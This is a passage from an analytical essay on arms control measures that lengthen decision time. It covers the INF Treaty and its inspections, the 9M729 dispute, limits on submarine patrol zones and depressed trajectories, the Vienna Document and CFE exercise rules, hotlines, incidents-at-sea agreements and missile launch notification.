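| 10,000 km | 32 minutes | A missile fired between continents |

A flight time of six to eight minutes therefore fits targets near the Soviet Union's western border, or a missile flying lower than usual. Moscow was about 12 minutes away, if the Pershing II could reach it. The difference hardly mattered for decision time, because the steps before any deliberation take an estimated 18 minutes for an American president.

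The dispute over the Pershing II's range was more important. The United States gave the range as 1,800 kilometres, enough to threaten airfields and headquarters in the western Soviet Union. A range of 2,500 kilometres would also have threatened the people who would order Soviet retaliation. The 108 warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, but they might have left nobody able to use it in an organised way. Soviet planners could not confirm the American figure and had good reason to plan for the longer range.

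The SS-20 could reach western Europe about as quickly, but of the European allies, only Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons to launch. Most European leaders worried about destruction and blackmail, not about how many minutes they would have to respond. The two sides could therefore agree to the treaty for different reasons. It gave Soviet leaders more time to respond to an attack, and it removed a large force of missiles aimed at western Europe.

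### How a range limit added time

The preamble to the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987) states the aims of strengthening strategic stability and lowering the risk of war. It does not mention decision time, and many of the people involved cared more about holding NATO together or cutting warheads. The ban still limited tempo, because it removed missiles with short flight times. Andreasen warned that if such missiles returned to Europe, leaders could again be consumed by fear of a sudden strike on their command systems.

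According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), each country had three years to destroy its missiles, launchers and support equipment. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, so inspectors never had to work out which kind of warhead a missile carried. The talks at first covered only Europe, but NTI notes that the two governments later extended the ban worldwide. Otherwise the Soviet Union could have kept mobile missiles in Asia and moved them west in a crisis.

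Destroying the missiles also removed the danger that the two sides would race to re-alert them in a crisis. A country that wanted its missiles back would have had to build and test new ones and train crews, which takes years.

The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, so an American submarine close to the Soviet coast could still strike about as fast as a Pershing II. The ban on ground-launched cruise missiles did less to slow a possible attack, because a subsonic cruise missile already needs more than two hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. But it flies low and may give little warning if radars miss it.

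There is no sign that the extra minutes led Moscow to delegate less. Most accounts date the Perimeter system to the mid-1980s, when the Pershing IIs were in West Germany, and Soviet leaders may have wanted it partly because of those missiles. But in 2011, two decades after the last Pershing II was gone, the commander of Russia's rocket forces said that Perimeter still existed. The treaty had removed one of the short-flight threats to the Soviet command but left the submarines in place.

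### What inspectors could see

The two governments first exchanged lists of where their missiles, launchers and bases were. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For 13 years they could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits each year. They named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to take them there. The Federation of American Scientists reported that American inspectors carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams in the early years of this work.

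Each country also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Americans monitored Votkinsk because it still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose container was large enough to hide a banned SS-20. The inspectors spent years there, and The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the work led to lasting friendships and some marriages.

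Few rivals have allowed each other this much access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring strong enough to catch cheating often exposes the monitored state to attack. In their model, state B can secretly build weapons and state A tries to catch it. If A has no inspectors in B's territory, a deal can last only if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

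Here *S* is the most that A can offer B for complying, which comes from what both save by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. In each period, B's effort to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*. The effort costs *k*, and *δ* is the weight both states give to the future. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

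Suppose that B has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the cost is negligible, and success would be worth five times the reward for complying. A must then detect about 44 percent of B's unsuccessful attempts, or B will cheat. If satellites and spies cannot detect that many, B can let inspectors in, which raises *τ*. But the inspectors may also learn where B is weak, and if they learn enough, A may do better by breaking the deal than by keeping it. When the least access that would satisfy A is more than B can safely allow, no deal is possible, although both states would be better off with one.

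Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships in the dockyards. Limits on the other forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it felt safe only while other countries did not know this.

In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American factories and stealth technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for permanent access to only one factory. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving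 the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. These measures would have missed some violations but caught enough of them, with much less risk of exposing secrets.

Most of the other inspections concerned missiles that were about to be destroyed, for example by burning or crushing, so inspectors learned nothing that would help find them in a war. The owner of a de-alerted mobile missile, by contrast, still depends on hiding it. A complete ban was also easier to check than a numerical limit, because after the deadline a single banned missile anywhere was a violation.

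The redesigned inspections are good evidence for the theory, but the Soviet change of mind is weaker evidence. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to believe the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If danger is whatever leaders believe it to be, almost any agreement can be explained afterwards by claiming that they thought the danger was small. Soviet politics was also changing rapidly under Gorbachev. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to the New Books Network's summary, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can itself make arms control possible. That explanation fits the Soviet change of mind at least as well as the theory does.

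The system did not cover missiles that belonged to allies. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* recounts that West Germany and four Warsaw Pact countries each decided to destroy their own shorter-range missiles, and did so between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspections. American and Soviet inspectors also needed the consent of the countries where the superpowers had based their missiles.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

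The right to inspect ended in 2001. By the American account, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher to more than 500 kilometres if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or on aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia allegedly hid its work by testing the 9M729 this way and then firing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

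The United States raised its concerns with Moscow in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said that it could fly less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that their missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Washington's objection to the display was reasonable, since nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container. Inspectors at test sites and factories might have settled the matter earlier, but neither country had a right to send them.

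The treaty's other weakness was that it bound only the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states, while other countries built up the same kinds of missile. Russia complained first. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* mentions that in 2005 Russia's defence minister raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart. American commanders later made a similar complaint about China. Admiral Harry Harris, who then led US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. China had little reason to join, because it would have given up most of its missiles while the United States kept its ships, submarines and bombers.

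President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. The dispute that led to its end was much more about whether Russia was complying with the treaty than about warning time, and the Russian missile at issue was a slow one. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, but that tolerating it could erode other arms agreements.

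The ban on the missiles of the 1980s worked. Inspectors confirmed their destruction, and neither country rebuilt them. The treaty failed later, when Russia developed a new missile after the inspections had expired. By then, relations were too poor for the two governments to repair the treaty.

### Missiles in Europe and Asia since 2019

After the treaty ended, President Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Putin also offered mutual inspections in October 2020. Americans could have checked Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, for 9M729s, and Russians could have examined the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 Washington said it was willing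 to discuss limits on deployment, but it broke off talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

Russia dropped its promise on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments of the Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, for exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Russia had already fired the Oreshnik, a much faster ballistic missile, at Ukraine, and three days before the announcement Putin said that mass production had begun. The Pentagon says that the Oreshnik is based on the RS-26, which Russia had tested to slightly more than 5,500 kilometres, the upper limit of the range covered by the treaty. Russia has since sent the Oreshnik to Belarus, from where an ordinary ballistic flight to Berlin takes about eight minutes.

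NATO has moved more slowly. In 2024 the United States agreed to base Typhon launchers and a hypersonic missile in Germany temporarily. In May 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (Höller, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had in effect shelved the plan. The next month, ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relayed a report that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. If that is right, Washington gave up a bargaining chip for nothing. In July Germany decided to buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reported in September that the first Tomahawk may not arrive until 2031.

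European diplomats are ready to talk to Moscow about limits on certain missiles, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times* of 10 November. Europe would promise not to deploy weapons it mostly does not have yet, while Russia would have to withdraw missiles already in place. The Soviet Union was in Russia's position in 1979 and agreed to a ban only after the Pershing IIs had arrived and Gorbachev had come to power. A new agreement would also need more members than the INF Treaty, because Germany will own its missiles and several European countries are developing their own. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to a world with three major nuclear powers.

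The Oreshnik and hypersonic missiles shorten decision time far more than the Tomahawk does. An agreement meant only to slow crises could ban the fast missiles and still allow cruise missiles, so Germany's purchase could go ahead. Russia would probably object, because it treats the Tomahawk as a serious threat in its statements about Typhon.

### Distance limits at sea

Moscow worried about short-flight missiles launched from the sea long before the Pershing II. After American Polaris submarines entered the Mediterranean, the Soviet Union proposed in 1963 that the region become a nuclear-free zone, according to the Italian research institute IAI. Neither superpower ever accepted a limit on where its missile submarines could patrol.

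Such a limit could add a lot of time to a missile's flight. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), a declassified intelligence memorandum, puts the flight time of the Soviet SS-N-8 submarine missile at about 13 minutes over 2,300 kilometres. From 5,500 kilometres away, a missile would take about 22 minutes. A submarine moving at 20 knots would need three and a half days to cover the extra 3,200 kilometres, so a government could not undo the measure in a sudden crisis. Andreasen suggested that the United States and Russia keep their submarines at or just beyond the edge of missile range, to compensate Russia for taking its silo-based missiles off prompt launch.

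The difficulty is checking compliance. Occasionally asking a submarine to surface would give a rough check, but Singer (2017) proposed a more continuous method. Each submarine would carry a sealed navigation device. Up to once a day, the device would release enough information to show that the submarine had not entered a forbidden zone, but too little to help an enemy find it. A drone could carry the message well away from the submarine before transmitting it. Lines of underwater microphones would cover the zone boundaries, and monitors in port would check that the devices were genuine. Singer wanted the zones for a different purpose, to help a country under attack rule out some of the possible attackers.

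Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is most severe here. The device would record the submarine's location, which must stay secret to keep the submarine safe, and a hacker who broke into the device could expose a country's whole survivable force. Singer thought the technology would need thorough study before any negotiation. Navies have also long resisted such limits. During the Cold War, a writer for the Naval Submarine League, an American association, complained that arms control advocates on both sides wanted to constrain submarines' movements.

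Longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines move back from the United States without an agreement. Their early missiles could fly no more than 2,400 kilometres, so crews had to cross the ocean and risk detection. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach the United States from waters close to home, where its own navy could protect the submarines. Soviet admirals wanted that safety, and the greater distance also gave American leaders more warning time. The CIA still thought Moscow might send a few submarines closer to hit urgent targets, and no rule would have prevented that.

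### A ban on testing low, fast flights

A missile can also arrive sooner by flying a depressed trajectory, which is lower, flatter and shorter than the path that needs the least energy. The CIA described one method, in which the missile climbs steeply out of the thick lower air, then tips over and uses its remaining thrust to flatten its course. The danger was that missiles launched from submarines on such a path might destroy bombers before they could take off, or command posts before they could send orders.

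The CIA did not believe that Soviet submarine missiles could fly depressed trajectories without extensive changes. Their guidance systems followed fixed steering programs, and the long, shallow descent would have overheated the warheads. The agency calculated that the inside of one warhead would warm by about 57 degrees Celsius, when Soviet designers seemed to allow no more than five. A decade later, Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, reached the more worrying conclusion that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away on such a path, though hardened targets would require a new manoeuvring warhead. The two studies covered different missiles, and the CIA assessed whether the Soviet missiles were ready to fly this way as built, whereas Gronlund and Wright calculated what the missiles and warheads could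 withstand.

Gronlund and Wright proposed to restrict the peak altitude of test flights, so that no country could practise the low path, and to ban the development of faster boosters and manoeuvring warheads. Each country could check the altitude rule with its own radars, satellites and ships. The CIA was highly confident that it would detect such tests and recognise their purpose. Nobody would need to board a submarine or enter a factory, so the trade-off between transparency and security would hardly arise. A government could still fire a missile on the low path in a war, but its commanders would have to rely on an untested flight for a surprise attack.

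The proposal would be harder to adopt now because the United States, Russia and China have all developed hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre and fly low for much of their route. In 1992 a test ban would have stopped a capability that no country was known to have perfected, but today it would require all three to give up weapons they have already built.

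## Advance notice of military exercises in Europe

Armed forces use AI mostly in conventional war, to sort surveillance images, suggest targets and steer drones. The main attempt to slow conventional war began in Europe in 1975, when governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce large military exercises weeks in advance so that nobody would mistake them for the start of an invasion.

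### Why exercises caused alarm

Before a large exercise, troops leave their barracks, trains carry tanks towards the training area, and supply units bring up fuel and ammunition. An army preparing to invade does the same things. Warsaw Pact troops held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the weeks before they invaded it in August 1968. A government that sees a neighbour's tanks moving can wait for proof of an invasion and risk being overrun, or send its own troops forward and risk starting a war by mistake.

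The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the notice rules today, traces them to the fear that either alliance might turn an exercise into a surprise attack. A NATO paper also gives a political motive. The Western allies thought that ambiguous Soviet military activity and Moscow's habit of pressuring other European states militarily were major sources of instability.

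### Notice, observers and inspections

The first rules, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, were modest. Thirty-five states promised three weeks' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary, and in the Soviet Union the promise covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders.

When talks on stronger rules opened in Stockholm in 1984, NATO members wanted concrete obligations, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. According to a U.S. Department of State history, a substantial agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections on its own soil. More than a year later, it also accepted inspections in the INF Treaty.

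The result was the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), usually called the Stockholm Document. (The CSCE later became the OSCE.) It doubled the notice period to 42 days and extended the rules to the Ural Mountains. By 15 November each year, every government had to send the others a calendar of its exercises planned for the next year. A government could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, and had to announce any with more than 75,000 a year before that. A government that kept these rules could not assemble a huge force at short notice to threaten a neighbour in a crisis.

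Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air. The host could dispute the reasons for an inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. It could close off sensitive sites, and it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

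The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons, "evaluation visits" to check the data, and a procedure for asking about unusual military activity. Governments updated it four times, most recently in 2011. Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the current thresholds, which are lower than those of 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
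|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, among other triggers |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | 3 a year | 3 a year, plus evaluation visits |

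All of these documents are political commitments, not treaties, so governments could revise them without parliamentary ratification. But a state that broke the rules did not violate a treaty. The rules mainly cover ground forces. Ships and aircraft count only when they support a land exercise or take part in a landing, so a state can prepare an air or missile attack without giving notice.

### The limit on tanks and artillery

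Advance notice of an exercise does not reduce the number of tanks a neighbour faces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. An army needs these weapons to break through a front quickly. An alliance that held all 20,000 tanks had to keep at least 3,500 of them in storage.

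Within its overall limits, the treaty set regional limits that thinned out the forces along the old front line and kept them further apart. An attacker would first have had to bring equipment forward from storage or distant regions, in numbers that others would probably notice. The treaty was therefore a tempo limit as well as a disarmament agreement. It put distance between rivals, as the INF Treaty did, and made some weapons slower to use, as de-alerting does.

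By the mid-1990s, members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991. Governments signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO members did not ratify it because of territorial disputes, including over the presence of Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended theirs.

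### How the inspections worked in practice

The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* reports an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document from 1992 to 2012. That is fewer than two inspections a year for each member state, but enough to make foreign officers a familiar sight at European training grounds. The OSCE credits the Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty with keeping Europe stable in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union's successors were dividing up its army. This is plausible but hard to prove, because few European governments wanted to attack one another in those years.

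The limit of three inspections a year became a weakness. In 2010 the OSCE described how governments rushed to inspect at the start of each year. Once a host had received three inspections, it could refuse any more until the next January. Armies had also shrunk, so most exercises no longer reached the thresholds. Even the deployments that preceded the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 were too small to require observers.

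Both Russia and NATO members wanted to modernise the rules, but at different times. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia made several proposals before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest because of the dispute over the CFE Treaty. Later in the decade, NATO members came to support modernisation, but Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded an end to what it called containment.

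### Snap exercises and divided exercises

The Stockholm Document exempted exercises from advance notice if a government held them without warning its own troops. Armies have a legitimate reason for such snap exercises, because a test of readiness is worth little if the soldiers know the date. The government has to notify other governments only when the exercise begins, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Inspectors who request entry in the first hour of a three-day exercise might not arrive until it is half over.

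The exemption covers the kind of sudden movement that the notice rules were supposed to make less alarming. Outsiders also cannot verify whether it applies, since they cannot know what a general told the troops. In late February 2014 President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, while other Russian soldiers were taking over Crimea.

A government can also divide a large exercise into parts with separate names and commanders and count each part alone, because the troop thresholds apply to forces in "the same exercise activity" under a single operational command. The main example is Zapad ("West"), a series of large exercises that Russia holds with Belarus. For Zapad 2017, the two governments declared about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that requires observers. NATO officials thought the real total was much higher.

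Zapad 2025 shows how hard such cases are to judge. Belarus first announced more than 13,000 troops. In May 2025 a Belarusian defence official said that the number would be nearly halved, and pointed out that observers would then no longer be mandatory, according to BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025). The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) cited a Lithuanian intelligence estimate of 30,000 troops in total, only 8,000 of them in Belarus. If that was right, the Belarusian part was too small to require even advance notice, and most of the troops were in Russia, which no longer admitted inspectors.

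Belarus still invited all 56 other Vienna Document states to observe, and an American military attaché attended. The organisers also moved the exercise in Belarus away from the western border, so its smaller size may have been a real concession to nervous neighbours. But a government can withhold such an invitation, which makes it much less reassuring than an obligation to admit observers.

### Ukraine's requests before the invasion

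Under Chapter III of the Vienna Document, a state worried about another's unexplained troop movements can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all members, which can make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russian forces were massing near its border. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that Russia refused to answer and denied that it had to, but allowed Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In January 2022, during a larger build-up, Russia stopped accepting inspections, citing the COVID-19 pandemic.

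On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia for the purpose, location, units and end dates of its military activities. More than 140,000 Russian soldiers were within striking distance of Ukraine at the time, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Russia's letter arrived a few hours after the 48-hour deadline, and Ukraine's foreign ministry said it could not count as a reply, Suspilne reported. Russia said it had no reason to attend any meeting because it was not conducting any significant military activity that required notice, according to Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting*. Its delegation in Vienna wrote on Telegram that the exercises were routine and scheduled, according to the state news agency TASS.

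At the same time, the Baltic states questioned Belarus about Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia that had not appeared on any calendar. Belarus attended the meeting on 14 February, but stated in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) that attending did not mean it accepted that the procedure applied. Lithuania thanked Belarus for its willingness to talk, which it contrasted with Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine.

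All the members except Russia met on 18 February for just over two hours. Six days later Russia invaded Ukraine. Some of its troops advanced on Kyiv from Belarus, where they had gone for the Union Resolve exercise. The founders of the rules had feared that an exercise would be used to launch an attack in this way.

### Warning without restraint

The consultation procedure was fast enough. All the members met within a week of Ukraine's first question, almost a week before Russia attacked. The procedure failed because Russia had decided to attack, or was at least keeping the option open, and a government in that position gains nothing from answering honestly.

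The rules did provide some warning. An innocent government could easily have cleared up the matter by admitting inspectors, as Russia had done the year before, so Russia's refusal was a bad sign. But it was ambiguous, because Russia had also refused to explain itself in April 2021 and had not invaded then. American officials had satellites and secret intelligence, so they did not need the procedure to find the troops. Several European governments knew of the same build-up and still doubted that Russia would invade. They did not know Putin's intentions, which neither a notice nor an inspection could have revealed.

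Warning is still valuable to the intended victim. Britain and the United States used the weeks before the invasion to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons. But the warning came mostly from the size and slowness of the build-up, which governments could see for themselves. The notice rules were designed to prevent wars that neither side wanted, so they would have been more useful if Russia had been conducting a real exercise and Ukraine had been about to overreact. There is no way to count how many such wars the rules have prevented.

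The CFE Treaty came closer to restraining an attacker, because a government that wanted to attack quickly would first have had to exceed the treaty's limits. But the treaty depended on members being willing to respond to a violation. By 2022 Russia had long since abandoned the limits, and no one was prepared to fight to restore them.

Advance notice of exercises probably has only a small effect on how much militaries delegate to AI. Officers who have known about an exercise for six weeks have less need for software that judges within minutes whether an attack has begun. But most military AI is used after fighting starts, when the time pressure comes from drones, artillery and the enemy's targeting software, and advance notice of exercises does not relieve that pressure. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) nonetheless treats the Vienna Document as a model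 for giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

### What remains in force in 2026

The Vienna Document is still politically binding on all 57 OSCE members, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Most still exchange data and host visits, but Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the rules only in part, and Russia has not applied them since March 2022. The system therefore works mainly among countries that do not expect to fight one another.

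In January 2023 Russia refused to supply the yearly data on its forces, arguing that Ukraine would get the information. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, had already complained that verification without trust becomes a source of intelligence. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman identified, and it is a serious objection for a country at war, even though Russia started the war. EU and NATO policy also limits verification, since it now rules out military inspections in Russia and Belarus (Graef 2025).

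Russia has not formally renounced the document, so the two sides could resume notices and inspections without negotiating a new text, but there is little sign that they will. In early December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, said talks with the West on conventional weapons were unworkable until they addressed what Moscow considers the root causes of the security crisis, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026). She also questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in a future agreement, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

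## Hotlines, incident rules and shared missile warning

Rivals can also save time without changing their weapons, by telling each other what they are about to do or by answering when the other side asks. Leaders then spend less of a crisis working out what has happened and have more time to decide how to respond.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's final acceptance on the radio to save time. The following June, their governments created the hotline by signing the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Kennedy (1963) said an "age of fast-moving events" needed quick and dependable communications. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American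 negotiators wanted to reserve the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated the message. A written message is harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters, and it gives the leader who receives it time to think.

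Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On the first morning of the war, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson, who replied about an hour later. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet naval crews nearby could have mistaken this for an American intervention in the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. Kosygin had some reason to believe the message, because the crews could see whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said.

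A hotline exchange that takes an hour is too slow to help once a missile with a half-hour flight time has been launched. The equipment is faster now, but someone still has to draft the question, and the other leader has to decide how to answer it. The hotline is therefore most useful in the hours and days before any launch, when one side might misread a movement of ships or aircraft.

In September 1971 the superpowers signed what is usually called the accidents agreement, which set out some occasions when they had to contact each other. Each government must guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. It must tell the other at once if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion, or if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also announce any planned missile launch that will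 go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Nobody outside the two governments knows how often they have sent such messages. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter complaining about the danger. Lawyers could argue over whether Washington should have contacted him first, since American sensors had detected nothing. Still, Karas thought the two countries could usefully build on such agreements by improving their communications and perhaps their warning systems.

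### Traffic rules for rival navies

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed one another at close range and cut across each other's bows. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

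The rules listed in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) are practical. Ships must stay well clear of each other, avoid hindering the other navy's formations and not manoeuvre against each other in busy shipping lanes. Surveillance ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships. FAS notes that each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, and a protocol signed in 1973 bans simulated attacks on civilian vessels.

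A captain who sees a gun turret swing towards the ship has seconds to decide whether to fire first. If both navies forbid pointing guns at each other's ships and train their crews to comply, captains seldom face that decision. The agreement also gives captains an alternative to retaliating after a dangerous encounter. They report it, naval attachés pass on the complaint, and officers from both navies meet once a year to review the cases.

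That review went ahead in 1980 despite serious tension between the two countries. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the Harlan County, a landing ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

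It is harder to establish whether the number of incidents fell. John Lehman, then US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a new pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, his officers raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This is good evidence about particular practices, because each side gave up something the other had complained about, but weaker evidence about the total number of incidents. Comparable public counts from before and after 1972 are hard to find, and relations were already improving when the agreement began.

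The rules also do not restrain a crew that has been ordered to act dangerously. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The U.S. and Russian navies still held their reviews that June and in July 2017, and EU Reporter (2017) described such encounters as the kind of incident they discussed.

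When Finland and Sweden were still outside NATO, the European Leadership Network found that only 12 members of the alliance had incidents-at-sea agreements with Russia. Many of Russia's neighbours, including Poland, Romania, Finland and Sweden, had none.

### A day's notice of missile launches

For the first few minutes, a missile test can look like the start of an attack. An agreement signed in May 1988 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead will land. An officer who sees a missile rise from the announced area on the planned date can dismiss the possibility of an attack almost at once.

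The notices travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices in Washington and Moscow with a permanent link between them. Leaders use the hotline in emergencies, while the centres handle routine messages between officials. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, the American office opened in March 1988, and the first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June. The office took on a wider role from 1991. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radars, and in 1995 Russia's radar crews had not received the notice of a Norwegian rocket launch.

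In November 2024, about 30 minutes before it fired the Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, Russia told Washington through the risk reduction centres that a launch was coming. American officers therefore had much less reason to fear that the missile was the start of a nuclear war. This protected Russia from a mistaken American response, but it didn't protect Ukraine from the attack.

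China has no launch notification agreement with the United States. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation* reports that Beijing has objected over operational security and intelligence gathering. The concern is reasonable, because a rival could use advance notice to learn when and where to send ships to watch a test. But China has accepted such an agreement with Russia, and it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

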